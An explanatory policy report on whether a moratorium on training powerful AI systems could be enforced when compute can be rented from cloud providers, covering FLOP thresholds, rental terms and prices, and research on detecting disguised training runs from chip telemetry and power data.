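# Rented cloud computing and the enforcement of a moratorium on training powerful AI systems, with the export controls on chips and cryptography

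## What a moratorium would forbid, and why rented computing is raised against it

A moratorium on training powerful AI systems is a legal ban, temporary or open-ended, on producing new AI models above a stated size. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. One of the many objections critics have raised since is that a ban would be unenforceable from its first day, because anyone with an account and enough money can rent cloud processors from a company such as Amazon or Microsoft and run almost any code on them.

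### Training runs, chips and clouds

An AI model of this kind is a very large set of numbers, called weights. In a training run, software feeds batches of data such as text or images through the model and adjusts the weights a little after each batch, so that the model's output gradually improves. The developer can then copy the weights and run the finished model, which is a separate process and takes far less computation for any single task.

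The usual measure of a training run is its total FLOP. One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes six FLOP for each weight in the model, multiplied by the number of word fragments in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments of text therefore needs about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, a six followed by 24 zeros. Developers use AI chips for such runs because these processors carry out many operations at once. Nvidia's H100, the usual chip for comparisons, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single H100 would need some 190 years to train the example model. Developers therefore link thousands of chips into a cluster, which is normally inside one data centre because the chips have to exchange results constantly.

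The developer does not have to own the cluster. It can rent computing power over a network from a company called a cloud provider. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, describes this service as renting the power of chips from anywhere in the world without physical access to them. Customers may use the rented machines to run a video game or a financial simulation, or to train an AI model.

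An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular destination. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issues licences for AI chips. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China and began to review them case by case. Such a licence governs where a chip goes. Much of the dispute over rented computing is about whether it also governs who may use the chip from a distance.

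### Bans, licences and voluntary pauses

A moratorium bans training above the threshold for everyone in the jurisdiction, however careful the developer. Licensing allows the same training run once a regulator has approved it. A company chooses a voluntary pause for itself and can reverse it.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, voluntarily postponed the pre-training of its next flagship model, the longest and most expensive stage, from November 2026 to the following January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), the company's smaller-scale research continued, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he would extend the delay if security had not improved enough by January. No outside authority could have punished Anthropic for ending the delay early.

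A bill now before the US Congress would begin with a moratorium and later move to licensing. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, proposes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and a pause on other advanced AI until a new federal agency is running and has set its rules. Developers would then need federal approval before deploying an advanced system, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Individuals who break the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. The summary lists export controls among the means of preventing superintelligence abroad but does not mention cloud providers. The bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, and the administration opposes even licensing, the milder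 option. Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before the release of new models, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

Support for some way to slow AI development has nonetheless grown inside the industry. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The signatories say the world lacks such tools today. In September Amodei, one of the signatories, published an essay proposing independent evaluators inside AI companies, joint control of the pace of development by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China on safety while US export controls stay in place.

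Amodei's sequel at the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), went further but stopped short of a ban. It still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Yet according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), the legislation he outlines would let the authorities block training when a model's capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards. OpenAI's leaders answered within hours with a proposal for flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass humans. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* quotes Casar's reply that blog posts are nice and laws are better. For enforcement, the gap between Amodei and Casar is narrower than it sounds, because an agency has to know that somebody is about to start a training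 run in order to block it, whether the law imposes a moratorium or only slows development.

### Where the lines fall

Most proposals would forbid training runs that exceed a compute threshold, measured in total FLOP. Two documents that propose an outright ban set the same threshold. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival. The other, *Taking control* (2023), is a policy paper that proposes three bands, with a ban at the top, regulation in the middle, and no restriction at the bottom, where most AI development takes place. The laws that governments have adopted also use thresholds, but only to decide who must report, document or assess something.

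| Instrument | Threshold (FLOP) | What happens above it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | 10^24 | Ban on training; monitoring starts at 10^22 | Proposal |
| *Taking control* | 10^24 | Ban on training | Proposal |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, House version | 10^25 | Ban on training and modification until the new department has set its rules | In committee |
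| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties for models presumed to carry "systemic risk" | In force |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Safety and transparency duties | In force |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 |

A developer who passes 10^25 FLOP takes on legal duties in Europe but would have to stop under the House bill. Thresholds vary even more widely across other treaty designs. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, describes one by Bilge that would reserve training above 10^23 FLOP for a joint international laboratory and sets a further threshold at 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP.

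The choice of threshold matters for the cloud objection because a run ten times larger needs ten times as many chips to finish in the same time. The MIRI draft gives the example of 16 H100s taking about a week to complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, which is roughly right if the chips work at their full rated speed throughout. On the same generous assumption, a week-long run of 10^24 FLOP takes 1,600 chips, and one of 10^26 FLOP takes 160,000. Lowering the threshold therefore extends the ban from runs that few customers could afford to runs that a customer with a modest budget could carry out on rented chips.

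There is also pressure to lower the threshold. *Taking control* points out that researchers regularly find ways to get a more powerful system from the same amount of computing. A threshold that marks the dangerous systems of one year will be too high a few years later, and lowering it brings smaller rentals within the ban. The MIRI figure is already slightly below the 3 × 10^24 FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025. According to the draft, between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 FLOP by the middle of that year.

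### Why the proposals aim at computing power

A developer needs data, algorithms, computing power and skilled people. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include researchers at OpenAI and several universities, makes the standard argument for regulating computing power. Data, algorithms and finished models are intangible, so they spread easily and one person can copy them without depriving another. Chips are physical objects, so a government can keep them out of someone's hands, count them and work out how much computing they can do. Large training runs are also conspicuous, since they often need thousands of specialised chips in a data centre that draws a lot of power.

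The supply chain adds to the case, because a small number of firms dominate chip design, fabrication and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* reports that one manufacturer, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips. It adds that the computing behind the leading models has roughly doubled every six months for a decade, so a developer at the frontier cannot easily do without the newest hardware.

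Sastry and colleagues list better algorithms, better hardware and deliberate evasion among the limits of the approach, along with small specialised models that could be dangerous despite modest computing needs. They defend control over industrial-scale computing but want governments to leave small-scale computing alone, for the sake of privacy. A moratorium with a high threshold fits that position much better than one with a low threshold.

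### The objection from the cloud

These advantages all depend on the chip being a physical object, and a renter never takes possession of it. The objection, in its strongest form, is that a government may know where every advanced chip is and still not know what any of them is computing. The chips stay with a lawful owner in a lawful data centre, among thousands of customers with lawful business. The provider sells raw processing time and does not usually read its customers' code, and with the right hardware encryption it could not do so. If one provider asks awkward questions, the customer can open accounts at others or rent in a country that has no moratorium. Training produces only a file of weights, which the customer can copy anywhere.

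Some people who favour regulation agree with parts of this argument. The Carnegie Endowment judges cloud computing "more than sufficient" for training frontier models. The UN Scientific Advisory Board accepts that developers can get round checks based on chip location or shipment records by renting data-centre capacity in another jurisdiction.

The US controls on chip sales to China, which date from October 2022, are also a precedent of sorts. *Controlling Access to Advanced Compute via the Cloud* (2023), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, found seven months later that the controls did not cover cloud services, so Chinese companies could still use restricted chips through a provider. CNAS (2023) repeated in October of that year that barred buyers could still train models by smuggling chips or renting them legally. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 still include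 cutting off remote access from China to data centres. The episode is good evidence that controlling shipments alone leaves renting open, but weaker evidence that a rule aimed at renting would fail, because the Chinese customers in the CNAS analysis had no such rule to evade.

Not all critics of a moratorium make the cloud argument. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems*, a commentary on the 2023 open letter, argues that the US government will not conduct Prohibition-style raids on companies and lacks the staff and technology to verify compliance across the country. A moratorium would therefore probably rely on companies and universities to certify that they were doing no forbidden work, and officials would have no easy way to identify everyone who must certify. Without a whistleblower, violations would be "nearly impossible to detect". The commentary contrasts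 uranium and centrifuges, which are scarce, hard to handle and of limited use, with data and computing power, which are "readily accessible" and have endless permitted uses.

The commentary does not mention cloud providers, export controls or cryptography, although the chip controls were already in force when the letter appeared. It comes closest to the subject with the phrase "readily accessible", which is fair for a few dozen chips but doubtful for a hundred thousand. The point about permitted uses is harder to answer, because even a very large rental does not prove that a forbidden training run is taking place.

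The commentary's account of enforcement also leaves out the companies that sell computing. A government that cannot list every possible developer may still be able to list the companies with enough chips to host a forbidden training run. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system along these lines, in which developers would notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and providers would check for that notification before supplying large amounts of computing.

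Whether such a system could work depends first on how many chips a forbidden run needs. A customer renting a few dozen would be hard to distinguish from ordinary customers, but only providers with very large clusters can supply tens of thousands for months, and they have strong commercial reasons to know who is paying. It also depends on what a provider can infer about a customer's work without reading the code, and on whether a customer can stay under the limit by dividing one run among several accounts, companies or countries. Finally, the law must have jurisdiction over someone who can stop the run, and the provider, the customer and the chips may each be in a different country.

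## How renting works, and how much of it a frontier training run needs

To rent a processor, a customer opens an account with a cloud provider, enters an email address, a phone number and a payment card, and can usually start a small machine within minutes. Machines with the best AI chips take longer to get. Providers set a quota on how many machines of each type an account may run at once, and a new account's quota for large AI machines is often zero. The customer has to request an increase, and the provider may agree, refuse, or ask what the machines are for.

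With a quota in place, the customer chooses a location, an operating system and a machine, typically a server with eight AI chips. The provider's software starts the server and gives the customer administrator access over the network. The customer then works with its own code, installing training software, copying in the data, starting the run and saving the weights at intervals so that a crash destroys hours of work rather than weeks. The provider maintains the power, cooling and network and replaces broken parts.

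Customers pay for the time they rent a machine, whatever it computes. Tom's Hardware's *Firm rents four Nvidia H200s to test '80x cheaper' DeepSeek claim* describes a call-centre consultancy that tried running a Chinese model on a server with four H200 chips. The ordinary price was $18.37 an hour, or about $13,200 a month, whether the server was busy or idle. The firm paid half that by accepting spot capacity, which means spare machines that the provider may take back at short notice. The provider took this one back within minutes of the last test.

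### Reserving a cluster

Hourly rental suits a firm that needs one server, but a large training run needs hundreds or thousands of chips at once for weeks, so the customer has to reserve them. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business and the largest provider, sells short reservations called Capacity Blocks. According to AWS's *How Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks work*, the customer enters the type and number of machines, the length of the reservation, the earliest start and the latest end. AWS then offers a block with a start time, a location and a price. A block can start up to eight weeks ahead and last up to 182 days. AWS does not list the purpose of the work among the details the customer enters.

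The customer pays for the whole reservation when ordering and cannot cancel it. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* gives an example from March 2025 in which four servers, with 32 H100s in total, cost $6,041 in advance for two days, plus $347 for the operating system. AWS starts shutting the machines down half an hour before the reservation ends to clean them for the next customer.

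A customer can order at most 64 servers in one block this way, or 512 chips at eight to a server, according to AWS's *Capacity Blocks for ML*. An organisation can hold at most 256 servers, or 2,048 chips, across all its accounts on any one date. AWS places the machines in a single block close together on a fast network. Its documentation includes no such guarantee for machines in different blocks, and the customer cannot specify the placement. This is a drawback for a training run, because four full blocks may work poorly as one cluster.

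AWS can build much larger clusters than that. In *Amazon EC2 P6-B200 instances powered by NVIDIA B200 GPUs now generally available* (2025), it advertises clusters of tens of thousands of B200 chips, a faster successor to the H100. The limit of 2,048 is therefore a commercial choice about what to sell through a web page, and customers who want more have to talk to the company.

### Contracts of several years

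Customers with large and steady needs usually sign contracts for a year or more. They pay for the capacity whether they use it or not, and in return they know the chips will be available. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) mentions contracts of five to seven years for data centres in South-East Asia. A long commitment may also lower the price a little. SMM's *H100 five-year closed-end price rises to 84,000, index still consolidates*, a market report from China, includes a provider's five-year quote that is about 3 per cent lower per month than another quote for one year.

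By late 2026 these contracts had taken up most of the large blocks of capacity. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that AWS had no capacity left for 2026, had "largely sold out all the big chunks" for 2027 and had sold a good part of 2028 (CNA, *Amazon cloud capacity sold out through 2027, CEO Jassy says*, 2026). AWS holds some machines back for customers without contracts, but engineers quoted in InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold Out Through 2027, With On Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026) had trouble getting ordinary servers on demand, at AWS and at other providers. In October AWS also raised the price of Capacity Blocks by about 15 per cent. The increase extended to the A100, a chip two generations old, according to *Amazon-Aktie* (2026) on the German financial site finanzen.net.

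The shortage has changed how easily a stranger can rent a cluster. At the beginning of 2025, the specialist AI cloud Lambda offered up to 512 B200s "with just a click" on its sales page *1-Click Clusters™*, at $5.99 per chip-hour and without quotas or sales meetings. Lambda still advertises "self-serve" clusters, now of 16 to more than 2,000 chips. But its *AI cloud pricing* page lists the B200 at $8.87 to $9.86 an hour for terms of two weeks to a year, with a "Talk to our team" button beside each price.

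The cloud objection assumes that anyone with enough money can rent the chips, which was truer in early 2025 than in late 2026. But relying on the chip shortage to enforce a moratorium would be unwise. Supply may catch up, and a moratorium would free some of the chips that the leading laboratories now use for training, unless demand for running finished models absorbed them.

### The sellers

Three companies dominate the general cloud market. In the third quarter of 2026, AWS had 26 per cent of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, Microsoft 19 per cent and Google 16 per cent, according to figures from the market research firm Synergy Research Group in TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). The whole market was worth $167.7 billion that quarter. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) puts Oracle and Alibaba at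 4 per cent each, SpaceX and its AI business xAI at 3 per cent, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2 per cent each.

These shares cover all rented servers, storage and databases, and AI accounts for only about a third of the spending. The three leaders may therefore hold less than 61 per cent of the market for rented AI chips. CoreWeave rents out little except AI chips, so its 2 per cent of the whole market would be roughly 6 per cent of AI spending.

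CoreWeave, Crusoe, Nebius, Nscale and Lambda are specialist AI clouds, often called neoclouds. TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion* describes CoreWeave's revenue as growing from almost nothing to more than $1.5 billion a quarter in two years, and FastForward's *Microsoft, Google chip away at Amazon’s cloud dominance as neoclouds rise* put neoclouds as a whole on course for $23 billion in 2025. A regulator who dealt only with Amazon, Microsoft and Google would miss companies that can host very large training runs, but the list would still be short with those companies added.

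Marketplaces such as Vast.ai and Akash connect people who want chips with owners who have some to spare, and their prices are among the lowest. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated in October 2026, gives a range from $1.49 an hour at Vast.ai to $6.98 at Microsoft. The sellers on a marketplace are numerous and hard to supervise. A customer can easily rent a few servers there, but assembling a tightly linked cluster of several hundred chips is harder because the machines are in different buildings on ordinary network links.

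In co-location, a data centre leases out floor space, power and cooling, and the customer brings its own servers. The customer has to buy the chips rather than rent them, so a government that tracks chip sales may notice the purchase. The data centre, however, may know little beyond how much electricity the customer uses.

A new customer can rent a cluster of at most about 2,000 chips without negotiating, based on AWS's published terms and the more generous reading of Lambda's advertising. Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave may have higher or lower limits.

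### From FLOP to chip-hours

A chip-hour is one chip working for one hour. The number that a training run needs follows from a short formula:

chip-hours = total FLOP ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

Peak speed is the maker's figure for the number of operations the chip can perform each second, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the developer achieves in practice. It is always well below 100 per cent, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for results from other chips, and some break down. Around 40 per cent is reasonable for a well-run large cluster.

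An H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak of 990 trillion operations a second performs about 1.4 × 10^18 useful operations in an hour, so a run of 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 chip-hours. The developer can use many chips for a short time or fewer chips for longer. The table assumes a 90-day run.

| Size of run (FLOP) | H100 chip-hours | H100s for 90 days | Cost at $2.95 an hour | Cost at $5.97 an hour |
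|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 0.7 million | 325 | $2.1 million | $4.2 million |
| 10^25 | 7 million | 3,250 | $21 million | $42 million |
| 10^26 | 70 million | 32,500 | $207 million | $419 million |

The lower price is a market estimate for 28 November 2026 from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). The higher one is the AWS rate for Capacity Blocks after the October increase, as listed by IntuitionLabs. Other measures fall between the two or slightly below. In mid-October, specialist clouds were completing rentals at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

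None of these prices comes from an order for 32,500 chips. A buyer of that size might negotiate a discount, but in a market this tight the order could also push the price up. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites data showing that prices had risen since January by 35 per cent for the H100, 120 per cent for the B200 and 160 per cent for the H200. The table also leaves out failed attempts, smaller experiments, storage and salaries, which a developer has to pay for before it has a finished model.

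A training run on newer chips needs fewer machines but currently costs more. AWS's B200 servers are up to 125 per cent faster than its H200 servers, and an H200 computes at the same speed as an H100, so a B200 can do the work of up to 2.25 H100s. At the November market price of $9.52 an hour, however, a B200 costs more than three times as much as an H100. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 14,400 B200s for 90 days and cost almost $300 million, compared with $207 million on H100s.

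The estimates are most sensitive to utilisation. At 30 per cent, the smallest run in the table needs 433 chips instead of 325, and an inexperienced team's utilisation could be lower still. A developer that trains partly with 8-bit numbers can get more operations a second out of each chip, and so could need fewer chips.

### How real models compare

Meta published unusually detailed figures for Llama 3.1 405B, its largest open model of 2024. The run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and about 31 million H100-hours on as many as 16,000 chips. The formula gives 27 million H100-hours, which is somewhat low. Meta's overall utilisation works out at 35 per cent.

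DeepSeek-V3, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, is more troubling for a moratorium. DeepSeek reported training it in about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. One organisation can reserve the same number of chips through the AWS web page. Self-service rental was therefore enough to train a model at about three times the limit in the two proposals for an outright ban, at least for a team as skilled as DeepSeek's.

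The largest models far exceed that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimated about 5 × 10^26 FLOP for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025. Under the table's assumptions, such a run needs about 160,000 H100s for 90 days and costs about $1 billion at the lower price. No estimate was found for the closed models of 2026. If training compute has kept doubling every six months, the rate given in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's report, the largest of them passed 10^27 FLOP, but this is an extrapolation.

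Whether a rental is small depends on which of these sizes it is compared with. Tan discusses a Shanghai start-up that had remote access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the family that includes the B200, and judges this enough to adapt a frontier model but orders of magnitude too little to train a new one. That judgement is fair for a training run the size of Grok 4's. But if those chips are as fast as B200s, they could complete a run of 10^25 FLOP in about two months, and the House version of the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would make that run illegal.

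### How the leading laboratories get their computing

The companies that train the largest models do rent, but through partnerships with the largest cloud companies rather than in the way the cloud objection suggests. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the high initial cost of building data centres and the economies of scale in running them. It found that the most advanced research took place either inside the largest cloud companies or in partnership with them. At the time, OpenAI worked with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon and Google, while Meta and Google ran their own data centres.

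Such a partnership is much closer than an ordinary customer account. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic. The provider often builds data centres for one particular customer and knows years in advance how much power that customer will need. If a moratorium became law, Microsoft could not plausibly claim not to know that OpenAI trains AI models.

The line between customer and provider has since become less clear. Anthropic and SpaceX first entered Synergy's list of the ten largest cloud companies in the third quarter of 2026 (Haranas, 2026, *Cloud Market Share Q3*). Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, told TelecomTV that AI laboratories and specialist clouds are both partners and competitors of the established providers. Some laboratories are also buying more of their own hardware. Elon Musk said in the autumn that SpaceX had borrowed $40 billion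 for chips and data centres, according to Asianet Newsable.

A laboratory that owns its cluster has no outside provider to check on it or cut it off. Heim and colleagues anticipated this problem and argued that a company should not escape the rules by treating its own use as internal. For a moratorium, this gap is at least as serious as anonymous rental, although it concerns a handful of very visible companies whose data centres a government can easily find.

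Rented capacity remains important even to the richest developers. In *The Great GPU Shortage*, the newsletter SemiAnalysis attributes the run on chips in the spring of 2026 partly to Anthropic, OpenAI and newer laboratories spending the capital they had raised. If companies with billions of dollars have to compete for capacity, a secretive newcomer with the same ambitions will find it even harder to get.

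### Which runs anyone can rent

At 10^24 FLOP the objection is broadly right. The run needs 325 H100s for three months, and a single AWS block of 512 would finish it in just over eight weeks. The customer would book nine weeks and pay about $4.6 million in advance. That is a lot of money for an individual, but not for a start-up with ordinary venture funding, a criminal group or a government department. The customer also needs engineers who can run a cluster of this size, and in late 2026 may have to wait for a free block. But the order would not look unusual to AWS, which lists model training among the service's common uses.

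A run of 10^25 FLOP is on the border. An organisation that reserved its full allowance of 2,048 H100s would need 143 days, which fits within the maximum term. With B200s it could finish in as little as nine weeks. A new customer could therefore, in principle, complete a run that the House bill would ban, and do so without speaking to a salesperson. But it would have to find four full blocks free at the same time, in a suitable location, during a shortage, and then make them work together. It would also have to pay over $40 million in advance, far more than any payment card will allow, so somebody at AWS would probably take an interest in the customer before the run began. The same run would cost about $28 million on Lambda's largest advertised clusters, but the customer would have to talk to the sales team first.

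No such route exists for 10^26 FLOP. Even with B200s and the full 182 days, the AWS allowance yields less than 3 × 10^25 FLOP, so the customer would need three or four times as many chips as one organisation can rent through the web page. It must either negotiate with a provider that has a cluster of that size or divide the run among several organisations or providers, which creates technical difficulties. The possible sellers are few, but some are much smaller than Amazon. Tan mentions a $1.2 billion contract under which a Japanese provider gives Tencent access to 15,000 B200s, which would be just about enough for 10^26 FLOP in 90 days.

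The strength of the cloud objection therefore depends largely on the threshold. Customers planning runs above 10^26 FLOP have to negotiate with a provider anyway, and a government could require the provider to check them at that stage. But the two proposals for an outright ban set the threshold at 10^24 FLOP, and a customer can order everything it needs for a run of that size from a web page. Under such a ban, providers would have to examine thousands of routine orders and distinguish the few forbidden runs from the many lawful ones.

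## What a provider can tell about the code it runs

A provider looking for a few forbidden training runs among thousands of lawful orders would already have a good deal of information about its customers' work, which it needs to bill them correctly and keep the machines running. Heim and colleagues conducted six interviews with commercial providers and read the privacy policies of companies such as AWS, Google and CoreWeave to find out what providers collect.

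| Information | Examples | Does the provider collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the customer | Name, billing address, card details, times of access | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| For billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| About the cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
| About each machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | Yes, but probably at a cost in speed |
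| About the work itself | Code, data, training settings | No | Not applicable |

The provider also meters the data entering and leaving the cluster and charges for storage, so it may know that a customer has copied in 40 terabytes, roughly the size of a training text of 10 trillion word fragments. It does not know whether the files contain text or film, and it does not know the purpose of the work unless it asks. Providers' terms let staff open customers' files only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or when the law compels them. Legal compulsion would help an agency investigate a customer it already suspected, but would be less useful for identifying suspects.

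A provider can use billing records to clear many customers without further inquiry. Heim and colleagues call this method compute accounting. In its simplest form, the provider uses the chip-hours billed to calculate the most FLOP the customer could have performed. A customer with fewer than 130 H100s for 90 days cannot reach 10^24 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, even at full utilization. The corresponding number for 10^26 FLOP is 13,000 H100s. A cautious provider would halve both numbers to allow for 8-bit arithmetic.

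A customer above the threshold could also have trained twenty small models, served a finished model to the public, or left the chips idle. To tell these apart, the provider has to find out what the chips were doing.

### The signs of a training run

Workload classification means inferring the kind of computation from outside signs, which is possible because training and running a model make different demands on the hardware. To run a finished model, the chips pass the input through the weights once, in a forward pass. Training adds a backward pass, in which the chips work out how each weight should change, and then they update the weights. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text takes about three times as much as reading it with the finished model.

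In a large training run, thousands of chips compute at the same time, pause to exchange results, and start again. Heim and colleagues expect such a run to keep its chips almost constantly busy, produce regular traffic between machines, and exchange little data with the internet. When a company serves a finished model, by contrast, requests arrive from outside at irregular intervals and answers go back.

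Scientific simulations, like AI training, can occupy many chips steadily for weeks. The number format gives a provider some help in telling them apart, since AI work more often uses short, imprecise numbers. But *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that precision is unlikely to separate training from running a model, because some developers use 8-bit numbers to train large models too. Repeated changes to the weights in a chip's memory would be a more direct sign of training. The paper rates the feasibility of this method as medium, with up to three years of work needed. However, monitoring memory brings a provider much closer to reading its customer's data than measuring power use does.

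### How well detectors work

Early experiments mostly used jobs that nobody was trying to disguise. Heim and colleagues described classifiers that told ten types of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy, using records of more than 3,000 jobs from an MIT computing system. They doubted that the result would carry over to a commercial cloud, because researchers in this field had mostly run the jobs themselves on a few kinds of hardware. They added that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high if an error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed privacy-preserving classification and resistance to deliberate deception as unsolved problems.

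Three studies from 2026 directly address deception. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) recorded nine readings that Nvidia chips already produce, including power draw, temperature, memory use and clock speed. It took them once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to the B200. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, the use of finished models, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and video rendering. From 30-second samples, the detector distinguished training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy. It wrongly labelled 3.06 per cent of non-training samples as training.

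The pair then spent five rounds designing disguises for training runs and retraining the detector on them. Against a kind of disguise that was missing from its training data, the detector was right 95 per cent of the time on average. It did worst when the evader knew exactly how it worked, recognising between 43 and 87 per cent of the training. Runs on several linked chips were easier to detect than runs on one, at 99.6 per cent or better, because the traffic between chips is a further sign of training. This is encouraging for a moratorium, which is about large clusters, but the experiments used at most eight chips at a time.

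All these figures assume that nobody has tampered with the readings, as Rahman and Tajdari make clear. Rahman works at MIRI, which proposed one of the outright bans. The condition is hard to meet on a rented server, because the customer has administrator access and often runs the software that reports the readings, so the provider would need its own connection to the chip.

An instrument outside the chip avoids that problem. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single H200 and took ten million readings a second, for five seconds at a time. They tested 17 AI models and 25 other kinds of work, and distinguished training, running a model and non-AI computing with 97 per cent accuracy. The weight update was the easiest part of training to recognise. Four methods of disguising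 training slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. A detector trained on three of the methods caught at least 99 per cent of runs that used the fourth, except in one case, where it caught 48 to 88 per cent. Adding a rule aimed at the weight update raised this to at least 98 per cent.

Attaching a probe to every chip in a large data centre would be laborious, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a way to detect training from the power supply of a whole facility. During training, power rises and falls about once a second as the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results. The rate drifts as chips overheat or network links become congested, so the detector tracks it with a method that sonar operators and gravitational-wave astronomers use for faint signals whose frequency changes. It found at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs from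 five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. It needs only a meter that takes two readings a second.

Kimpson and colleagues tried eight ways of hiding training, and only one seriously weakened the detector. In its strongest form it concealed training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute periods. By combining the evidence from a whole day, however, they still caught 87 per cent of such runs, with a false-alarm rate of about one in a thousand. Nearly all the remaining runs would have escaped however long the test went on. A model trained this way needed 93 per cent more computation to become as good as one trained without the disguise. If the same increase applied to a run of 10^26 FLOP, the price at November's market rate would rise from $207 million to about $400 million. The model in the test had only 30 million weights, so the increase for a frontier model could be quite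 different.

The weakness of this study is that its power data came from a simulation. Operators do not publish measurements for whole facilities, and the researchers had to devise their own model of how much power finished AI models draw. They also assumed that one job took up 90 per cent of the power for AI work. That is plausible for a laboratory with its own data centre, but a customer with 325 chips in one of Amazon's buildings would use too small a share of the total to detect. A cloud provider would have to meter individual racks, which it can do more easily than an outside inspector because it knows which machines each customer is renting. Some operators install equipment that smooths a data centre's power draw for the sake of the grid. This equipment can also remove the rhythm unless the meter sits between it and the chips.

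None of the three detectors shows whether a training run exceeds the size limit a moratorium would set. Small training runs would remain lawful, and they have the same rhythm as large ones. The provider therefore has to combine the detector with the billing record, which puts an upper bound on the run's size.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that classification depends on training and running a model having distinct signatures, and that these may converge. Reinforcement learning, now a common stage of training, already makes the two harder to tell apart, because the model spends much of its time producing answers, as a finished model would, and the developer updates the weights in between. Kimpson and colleagues tested only training in which all the chips stay synchronized, so their results do not cover methods that work without this synchronization.

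### Rare offences and false alarms

A detector's accuracy figures are a poor guide to how it would perform in practice, because forbidden runs would be very rare. Suppose, for illustration, that a provider handles 100,000 jobs a month, 10 of them forbidden, and that its detector catches 90% of the forbidden jobs and wrongly flags 1% of the lawful ones. In a typical month it would flag 9 forbidden jobs and about 1,000 lawful ones, so fewer than 1% of the flagged jobs would be forbidden.

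If the provider screens only the 500 largest jobs, and all 10 forbidden ones are among them, the same detector still catches 9 but raises only about 5 false alarms, so nearly two flags in three are correct. A provider could reasonably contact 14 customers a month and ask them to explain what they are doing. It would need a sizeable department to question a thousand, and those staff would spend almost all their time asking innocent companies about confidential work.

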